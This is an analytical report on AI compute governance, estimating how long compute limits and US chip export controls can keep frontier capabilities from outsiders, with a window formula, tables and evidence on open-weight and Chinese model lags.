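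The private tests have flaws that can instead make open models look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, whose technical faults can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen most of its problems, which could have raised its models' scores. The true gap on private tests may therefore be somewhat less than 8 to 10 months.

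The gap between open and closed models could still be larger in ordinary work than any test shows. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that it might be, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. A little evidence supports this. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined ones.

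An open model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out and grows until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka's release-day lags will therefore tend to be shorter than Epoch AI's daily average for the same models.

All of these figures also measure only how long open models took to match capabilities they have already matched. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber skills from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would repeat them. Six months later, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, so the lag for that capability was already longer than most of the averages in the table.

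The starting date of the lag is also uncertain. Every study counts from a closed model's public release, but developers may have had the capability for months before that, and some never release their strongest models. If the control window opens when a capability first exists anywhere, it is longer than these lags. For defenders who can use a capability only after release, the published lags are closer to the time they have.

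The studies disagree on the trend. AISI found the gap in cyber skills narrowing, while *How far behind are open models?* found that the general gap had widened since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests can compare models across several years, because each test reflects what its makers considered difficult at the time.

For a general capability, open models most plausibly lag closed ones by 3 to 6 months on public tests and perhaps 6 to 10 months on unfamiliar problems. That lag depends on the decisions of a few companies, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, that train large models and give them away. If they stopped, computing would still get cheaper, but an outsider would again have to pay for a training run. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would face no lag.

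### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps explain how followers keep the lag short. The follower benefits from the leader's research and expert-written data without paying for either.

The saving can be very large when the follower starts from a free model. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B answered 47% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly in September 2024. The following January, DeepSeek released a version that scored 62% after being trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. That month, researchers at Stanford and other institutions trained another version, s1-32B, on just 1,000 worked examples from a Google model, and it scored 60%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost around $20 at the rate Karpathy paid.

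That figure excludes what Alibaba spent on the original model and what Google spent on the model that supplied the examples, costs the researchers didn't have to pay. Someone trying to match a known capability can therefore spend thousands of times less than the two developers did combined, as long as both models remain available.

American companies say that Chinese developers have done this on a large scale. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and in February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the practice was continuing. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of sending more than 16 million requests to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

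If each of those answers was 2,000 tokens long, 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for output from its Opus models at the time, they would have cost about $800,000, far less than training a leading model.

The accusations come from competitors with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and most of the evidence is private. DeepSeek has said that its training data, collected from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models but that the company did not include them deliberately. Even if Anthropic's count is right, it does not show how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Moonshot and DeepSeek also have strong researchers and publish their own new methods.

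Distillation seems to work less well for some dangerous skills. In 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of how well models can turn software flaws into attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and could not complete the hardest levels. The article suggests that distillation may be the reason. This may be because a distilled model can learn only from the answers it receives, and American companies block many requests for help with attacks.

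If so, the lag for such skills depends partly on what the leading companies let their models answer. A company that lets only its own staff use a model gives followers no answers to imitate. They may still know that the capability exists, and can try to reach it with their own data and chips.

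## How many years a compute limit lasts

An outsider who can download a model, or train a small one on a larger one's answers, can skip most of the compute used in the original training run. If every developer keeps its weights and answers private, the outsider has to train a model from scratch. A compute limit then lasts until the necessary training run is small enough for the outsider to do. Three numbers are enough for a first estimate of how long that takes.

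### The formula

Suppose that the first model with a certain capability takes C₀ operations to train, and that an actor outside control can muster at most Cmax. The requirement falls by a factor of g each year, so after t years it is C₀ / gᵗ. The control window closes at the time T when the requirement has fallen to Cmax:

C₀ / gᵀ = Cmax

Rearranging gives gᵀ = C₀ / Cmax, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the window:

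T = ln(C₀ / Cmax) / ln(g)

The ratio C₀ / Cmax measures how far behind the outsider starts. Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same number of years, whether it started at 10 or 10,000. Changes in g matter more, because squaring g halves the window.

### Sixteen chips

A treaty proposal gives a realistic figure for the outsider's compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a halt to progress towards AI that outperforms people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

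Suppose a capability first appears in a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and an outsider then runs 16 such chips for a year. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and a real training run might use 40% of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the outsider gets:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

The first run was 5,000 times as large, so the window is ln 5,000 / ln g years. If g = 3, the usual figure for the years up to 2023, the window is about 7.8 years. It is 3.7 years at g = 10, Ho's best guess for recent models, and 2.1 years at g = 60, the top of Scher's range.

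Nobody knows g well enough to choose between these. Scher's own forecast for 2026, published by MIRI, was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The window is 12.3 years at a factor of 2 and 1.6 years at a factor of 200. Errors in the other inputs change the window much less. For example, Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run uses 30% of a chip's full speed instead of 40%, which would lengthen the window by only three months at g = 3.

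The formula also leaves out the time the outsider needs to carry out the run, because it counts only the years until a year-long run becomes sufficient. An outsider who starts later can use a shorter run, because methods keep improving. If the run lasts d years and the chips perform R operations a year, the model is ready after ln(C₀ / (R × d)) / ln(g) + d years. That total is smallest when d = 1 / ln(g), which is about eleven months at g = 3, five months at g = 10 and three months at g = 60. With runs of those lengths, the model would be ready after 8.7, 4.5 and 2.7 years.

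These periods leave little time to build a control system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. A government that started when the capability appeared would finish 5.5 to 8 years later, which is too late at g = 10 but might be just in time at g = 3.

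### What a stricter limit buys

Cutting the outsider's compute tenfold adds ln(10) / ln(g) years to the window, which is 2.1 years at g = 3, one year at g = 10 and less than seven months at g = 60. The table shows the window for a first run of 10²⁷ operations and limits of different sizes.

| Chips the outsider can run for a year | Operations | Window at g = 3 | Window at g = 10 | Window at g = 60 |
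|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 160 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 or 2 | 2 × 10²² | 9.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |

Lowering the limit from 1,600 chips to 160 would be a modest burden, since few people own even 160. Lowering it from 16 to one or two would subject equipment worth about $50,000 to inspection, in university departments and small companies as well as data centres, and would add no more time than the first step. For the same reason, an outsider who smuggles in ten times as many chips as the rules allow gains only one or two years of the time the limit would otherwise last.

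This method cannot realistically lengthen the window a great deal. Doubling it from 7.8 years to 15.6 at g = 3 would take another 5,000-fold cut, which would leave the outsider with a small fraction of one chip. Reducing g from 3 to about 1.7 would also double the window.

### The same window in dollars

The calculation so far applies to an actor whom the law limits to a fixed number of operations. For an actor who can buy chips freely but has little money, the limit is the cost in dollars. Operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.49 a year as chips improve, so that cost falls by a factor of 1.49 × g each year.

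If the first run cost $1 billion and the outsider has $1 million, the ratio is 1,000 and the window is 4.6 years at g = 3, 2.6 years at g = 10 and 1.5 years at g = 60. Repeating the calculation with other budgets estimates when the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe would reach outsiders with more or less money.

| Outsider's budget | Window at g = 3 | Window at g = 10 | Window at g = 60 |
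|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| $1 million | 4.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| $10,000 | 7.7 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

The formula agrees with two estimates in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The paper estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, and that actors stuck with older chips, and so paying ten times as much for training, would be only two to three years behind. It assumed that the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 8.4 months and the performance of chips per dollar every 2.1 years. Together, those rates cut the cost about 3.7-fold a year, so the formula gives 5.2 years for a 1,000-fold drop. If only algorithms improve, it gives 2.3 years to make up a tenfold cost penalty.

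The difference between dollars and operations also affects how a government should word a limit. Scher and colleagues count in H100 equivalents, so a newer and faster chip uses up more of the allowance. If the treaty instead allowed $500,000 worth of whatever chips were on sale, the compute allowed would grow by about 50% each year. At g = 3, the window in the example would then shrink from 7.8 years to 5.7.

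### The nuclear rate

The estimates for a small centrifuge plant suggest that its cost fell by 4 to 5% a year, so g is about 1.04 or 1.05. At those rates, the cost would take 140 to 175 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million. Making a bomb programme ten times as expensive, or denying a country nine-tenths of its budget for one, would delay the programme by 47 to 59 years.

Nuclear controls could therefore be imperfect and still cause decades of delay, while a compute limit of the same strictness causes a year or two. This difference supports the third and fourth steps of the argument more directly than any comparison of price levels does. It does not explain why weapons spread slowly, because many governments had the money for a centrifuge plant long ago, and the formula gives a window of zero for them.

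If the limit is measured in SWU instead of dollars, the nuclear window never ends, because the SWU needed for a bomb do not fall over time. That makes g exactly 1 and its logarithm zero. A state that inspectors could hold to 1,000 SWU in total would never have enough for a bomb.

### The shortest route

Retraining is only one way to get a capability, and an outsider will use whichever way is quickest. The true window is therefore the smallest of several numbers:

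window = min(T by retraining, T by distilling, T until an open release)

Distillation shortens the window in the same way a smaller first run would. If a follower could save as much compute as DistilBERT did, C₀ would drop 33-fold, and the window for 16 chips would fall from 7.8 years to 4.6 at g = 3, and from 3.7 to 2.2 at g = 10. These figures are rough at best, because DistilBERT was a small early model and the higher estimates of g probably already include some savings from distillation.

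An open release makes most of this arithmetic irrelevant. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, however much compute an outsider has. An outsider with 16 chips would need 3.7 years to retrain a model, but may need to wait only half a year for someone else to publish one.

A limit of 16 chips would not stop that outsider from running the model either, because eight chips can hold a trillion-parameter model. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. It also says a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

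The paper adds that a government cannot safely undo a training run by ordering the developer to delete the model. Training leaves copies of the model on many chips, and nobody has a method for proving to a rival state that all of them are gone. Even an unreleased model can therefore be stolen for as long as a copy survives.

The longer windows apply only if control covers everyone who could train the model and give it away. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without binding anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These rivals have large data centres, so they start only slightly behind. At g = 10, a developer with roughly a third of the compute catches up in six months.

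### Pooling scattered chips

The value of Cmax assumes that the outsider's chips are in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways developers may be able to spread out a training run. Large companies could split it between their own data centres, and volunteers could contribute chips over the internet. The volunteer method matters more here because it would let people who each stay below a limit exceed it together.

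Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models of the time. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of the largest conventional runs had grown fivefold a year. If both rates held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this to happen this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips.

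The article uses Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, to gauge how far pooling could go. At its peak, the project performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, 100 times what the 16 chips do in a year. If Cmax is set to that total, the window in the example falls to 3.6 years at g = 3 and 1.7 years at g = 10.

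But scattered chips are less efficient. Extrapolating from small tests, Epoch AI suggests that a run spread over 10,000 participants might need about six times as much compute for the same result. That would lengthen the two windows again, to 5.2 and 2.5 years.

A pool that large is hard to keep secret because thousands of strangers have to join it, so it would suit an enthusiasts' project better than a terrorist group or a hidden state programme. Enthusiasts' projects often publish their models, though, which gives everyone else the capability. Pooling therefore threatens a compute limit mainly by adding another kind of developer who might publish a model.

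### When the first run is larger

A capability that initially takes more compute to reach stays under control for longer. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020, and the outsider's allowance stays fixed, a capability that first appears a year later starts with a C₀ five times as large. Its window is 1.5 years longer at g = 3 and eight months longer at g = 10.

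Sastry and colleagues likewise expect any given level of ability to become "somewhat less governable" each year. They expect compute limits to remain able to restrict the newest capabilities for as long as bigger training runs keep producing better models.

The formula also overstates the window if the developer of the first run was in a hurry and used more compute than the capability needs. Using five times as much, as xAI may have done with Grok 4, adds 1.5 years to the estimate at g = 3.

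Some capabilities don't need a large training run. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, according to Sastry and colleagues. The 16 chips in the example could perform that many operations in about six months, so the window for such a model is zero from the start. The 2023 US executive order addressed this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A threshold that low also covers more harmless work.

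### When g changes

The formula treats g as constant, but progress comes in steps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage over the older LSTM at about 77-fold for training runs of the size common in 2017. At g = 3, a sevenfold saving would shorten the window by 1.8 years, and a 77-fold saving would shorten it by about four.

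The long-run average already includes such jumps, so they do not change the expected length of the window, but they make its end hard to predict. Scher and colleagues point out that if the requirement fell by exactly a factor of three each year, governments would have plenty of warning that a limit was failing. If a single discovery caused a sudden drop, they might have almost no warning.

If the experiments on small runs are a good guide, g will shrink as the requirement does. Suppose g is 10 until the requirement reaches 10²⁴ operations and 2 after that. The first stage takes three years and the remaining fivefold fall takes another 2.3, so the 16 chips suffice after 5.3 years instead of 3.7. This example only illustrates the size of the effect, because nobody knows where g would drop.

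Gundlach and colleagues expect a compute limit to slow g, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically. A cap aimed at a few giant training runs would leave most algorithmic research unaffected.

A compute limit could stop working sooner if AI systems took over AI research. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho expects a shortage of compute to hold such systems back, but still gives about a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in a single year. At that pace, the 5,000-fold disadvantage in the example would disappear in about nine months.

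### One consumer chip

To keep a given capability out of reach permanently, a government would have to keep lowering its limit as the requirement fell. At g = 3, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half years. At g = 10, it would have to drop to a single chip after 14 months.

A single data-centre chip is still unusual and costs tens of thousands of dollars. A gaming card is the next step down. If it does a tenth of the work of an H100, it can perform about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in a year. The requirement in the example would fall to that level after 12.4 years at g = 3, 5.9 years at g = 10 and 3.3 years at g = 60. The real dates would probably be later, because a gaming card has too little memory to train a large model and because g may be low at this scale. If g falls from 10 to 2, as in the earlier illustration, one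 card would be enough after 12.6 years.

According to The Closing Window, controls based on compute would likely become infeasible at this point. The difficulty has more to do with who owns the cards than with how fast they are. A government can watch AI chips today because there are few of them and they go to recognisable buyers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Gaming cards are sold to households in ordinary shops, and their owners use them for games, video editing and schoolwork. Inspectors could not tell a dangerous training run from these uses without looking inside private computers.

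Scher and colleagues would accept inspectors in data centres and interviews with researchers, but they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

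## What chip export controls on China show

The limits in these calculations are hypothetical, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. No other government has tried controls on this scale, so the results of the US controls are the only practical check on the formula.

### How the rules changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. A company must apply for a licence to send a listed chip to China, and for most of the period BIS refused applications by default. The restrictions on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making its own replacements for the chips it can't buy.

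The first version of the controls was easy to work around. Nvidia altered its best chip to fall just under the limits and sold the result, the H800, to Chinese companies for about a year. BIS then rewrote the rule in October 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the new version changed the measurements that decide whether a chip needs a licence. It also required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just below the limits and to get a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

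In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world in tiers and covered some model weights as well as chips. The Trump administration abandoned it on 13 May, two days before it was due to take effect (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

Policy towards China then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's slower H20 chip, and it allowed them again about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule that had extended the agency's restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more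 powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would now judge each application for a chip of the H200's class on its merits. China could receive at most half as many units of a given chip as American customers did, an American laboratory had to test the shipments first, and the buyer had to screen remote users.

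The rules tightened later in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models for the first time, ordering Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The department later reversed its ban on Fable 5.

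The biggest change came on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips pass through them to China.

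A Chinese company can still do a lot below that threshold. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1.

### What China could buy, rent, smuggle or make

Chinese companies could legally buy weakened chips for most of these four years. When the stronger H200 became available in 2026, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the H200 is better than the Chinese chips available to them, and think Beijing wanted to force the laboratories to buy from domestic chipmakers. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

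Renting was also legal in many cases. The controls applied to whoever received the chips, so a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips over the internet in a foreign data centre that someone else owned. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping this practice in August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it. The November rule targets some of these rentals, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

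Smuggling of AI chips into China appears to be large, though its scale is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues caution that import and export records never match exactly, partly because China records where goods were made and the exporting country records where it sent them. They still conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips, which is within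 Epoch AI's range.

The official response has included the November rule and a hearing on 3 December, at which the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries.

Chinese chipmakers have so far added little to the country's supply of AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could be around 1% by 2028. The restrictions on chipmaking may have worked better than the restrictions on chips, since Chinese companies found ways to obtain Nvidia's products but have not been able to make substitutes in large numbers.

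### The gap in chips

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72% in the United States, a sevenfold gap. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the US Federal Reserve put the American share of high-end AI compute at 74% and the Chinese share at 14% in October 2025, a fivefold gap.

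The gap looks larger between individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The export controls probably contributed to the decline, but so did a gap in investment. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web (2026), so American companies would have bought far more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls.

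### The gap in ability

The Next Web reports that in May 2023 the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on the tests in Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with a reported training cost of about $6 million, which covered a single successful run and excluded research and chip purchases. R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 143 for o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so R1 was about three months behind.

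The gap widened for the rest of 2025. Four Chinese models released between July and December, two from Alibaba and one each from Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored about 145. Over the same months the best American score rose from at least 147 to 154. The nine-point gap at the end of the year amounts to a lag of more than seven months. Each score is uncertain by several points, but four models from three companies are unlikely to have stalled at the same level by chance.

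The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes the AI Index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. But a lead of a few per cent can still represent months of work. The nine-point gap at the end of 2025 was only 6% of the American score.

Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and that GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Catching up took longer in the previous generation, when DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to close the gap that OpenAI's first reasoning model opened in September 2024. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but their own staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

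In May 2026, however, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put Chinese models about eight months behind and falling further back, according to the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter there read the results as a sign that DeepSeek tunes its models for public tests, but added that a less charitable reader could object that only the US government can run some of CAISI's tests. The lags measured in the autumn were shorter, at six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber skills and two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability.

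### What the falling cost of a capability predicts

The formula for the control window assumed an outsider with a fixed amount of compute. China's compute has grown, which shortens the window. If it grows by a factor of k each year while the requirement falls by a factor of g, the two meet after:

T = ln(C₀ / Cmax) / ln(g × k)

The table uses the three estimates of the chip gap in place of C₀ / Cmax. It shows the lag in months if China's compute stays flat (k = 1) and if it grows fivefold a year (k = 5), the rate at which the largest training runs have grown since 2020.

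| Gap in compute | Flat, g = 3 | Flat, g = 10 | Growing, g = 3 | Growing, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (Federal Reserve) | 18 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 7-fold (national shares since 2022) | 22 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 14-fold (Horinger and Colossus 2) | 29 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

China's observed lags of 4 to 14 months fit most of this table. Only the column with flat compute and g = 3 predicts a much longer lag. Chips can matter even though the lag is short, because a country with a seventh of its rival's compute should be only six to ten months behind if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year.

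The fit is loose because national totals are a poor substitute for the size of one company's training run. The formula also predicts no lag between countries with equal compute, but followers usually trail for other reasons too, such as less experienced staff or worse data.

Individual models fit less well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6 on the index and took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 141.8 with about an eighth of the compute, a reduction that should take 11 months at g = 10. Anthropic may have used more compute than its score required, as xAI probably did with Grok 4, or DeepSeek may have trained for the tests or learned from other companies' models.

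### The argument that the controls failed

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls backfired. In their account, the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed over three years of tightening, and the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

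R1 is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. R1 shows that the first version of the controls was too loose, but not what a country limited to weaker chips could have done.

The traffic figure is also weak evidence about chips in China, because American hosts such as Fireworks run many of these models, so their use can grow without any extra Chinese compute. It is also unclear whether the shortage made Chinese models efficient. American companies have strong reasons to save on training too, and Alibaba and DeepSeek might have done the same with plentiful chips.

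### The argument that the controls slowed China

Just Security's article attributes the American lead partly to compute. It attributes much of China's progress to ways around the controls, including smuggling chips, using data centres in South-East Asia and copying the outputs of American models. It cites a senior US official who said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's fastest. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that the controls have left China with a "large and growing deficit" in compute.

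On this view, export controls should have effects where large quantities of chips are essential. For example, they should limit how many customers a company can serve, because each answer uses computing power. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Chinese companies charge less, so revenue understates how many people they serve.

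The Chinese models of 2025 for which Epoch AI has reasonably firm figures took between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and R1 in January took almost as many as Kimi K2 Thinking did in November. Epoch AI's rougher estimates for leading American models of that summer are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Chinese scores stalled during the same months, as this argument predicts. They rose again in 2026, though by then Chinese companies were renting chips abroad.

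Judging by the formula, smuggling explains less of the catch-up than this argument implies. If smuggled chips were a third of China's compute, perfect border enforcement would have made the gap in compute 1.5 times as large, adding about four months to the lag at g = 3 and two months at g = 10. Copied outputs could have mattered more, because they reduce the compute a follower needs instead of adding to its supply.

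The argument is also hard to refute as it stands, because its supporters can credit the controls when China falls behind and blame leaks when it catches up.

### Evidence that would settle it

Epoch AI's record of how far Chinese models lag starts in 2023, after the controls began in October 2022. Nobody has measured the earlier gap on the same scale, so it can't be compared with today's.

CNAS describes the cleanest test for copying, which is to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied outputs, and compare the results. An outsider would need the developer's model, its private data and the copied outputs, and would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and software tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could mean either that developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or that they chose to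 work on the most useful ones. CNAS instead proposes smaller experiments and research into the companies that resell access to American models.

The November 2026 rule may be a better test. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If rented chips have kept China close, Chinese models that start training after that date should fall further behind. If the lag stays at four to eight months through 2027, a lack of compute was probably not holding China back. Stockpiled chips would delay any effect, and Nvidia's withdrawal from China at the same time will make it harder to tell which change mattered.

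A count of the answers Chinese companies serve from chips inside China would also help, since chip controls should limit that number even if every model were copied. Nobody has published a reliable count.

### Why the results do not carry over to small groups

China started with perhaps a seventh as much compute as the United States, while an outsider limited to 16 chips starts with about 1/5,000 of the compute needed for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. China's quick recovery is therefore not evidence that a small group could soon retrain a leading model.

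Unlike any small group, China can also subsidise a chip industry, take in smuggled hardware worth billions of dollars and bargain with Washington, which loosened its rules as part of a trade truce. However, the controls were not designed for small groups. They mostly depend on where a company is headquartered and where its chips go, so 16 chips in a university in a friendly country would need no licence.

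A small group may also need only one working copy of a model, so the controls affect it mainly through what Chinese developers publish. If the controls delay the next Kimi or GLM by three months, everyone waiting to download it gets it three months later.

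## Ways to make a compute limit last longer

Export controls try to reduce the compute that an outsider can gather, which the window formula calls Cmax. A government can also try to change the formula's other two quantities, C₀ (the compute needed to reach a capability) and g (the rate at which that requirement falls). Most proposals focus on Cmax because chips are easier to count than ideas.

The table shows how many years each kind of change would add in the earlier example. In that example, an outsider with 16 chips takes 7.8 years at g = 3, or 3.7 years at g = 10, to match a training run of 10²⁷ operations.

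| Change | Quantity | Years added at g = 3 | Years added at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the limit from 16 chips to 8 | Cmax | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Prevent distillation that would save 33-fold | C₀ | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Make software progress take twice as long | g | 7.8 | 3.7 |

The 33-fold saving is the one DistilBERT achieved. Slowing software progress adds the most time, but it means controlling what people discover and publish.

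### Denying followers the cheap routes

A government can try to make a compute limit last longer by keeping followers from matching the first developer's capability with less compute. It would have to stop developers from publishing their models' weights and limit who can collect the models' answers. These restrictions would mostly burden companies, universities and hobbyists who use open-weight models for harmless work.

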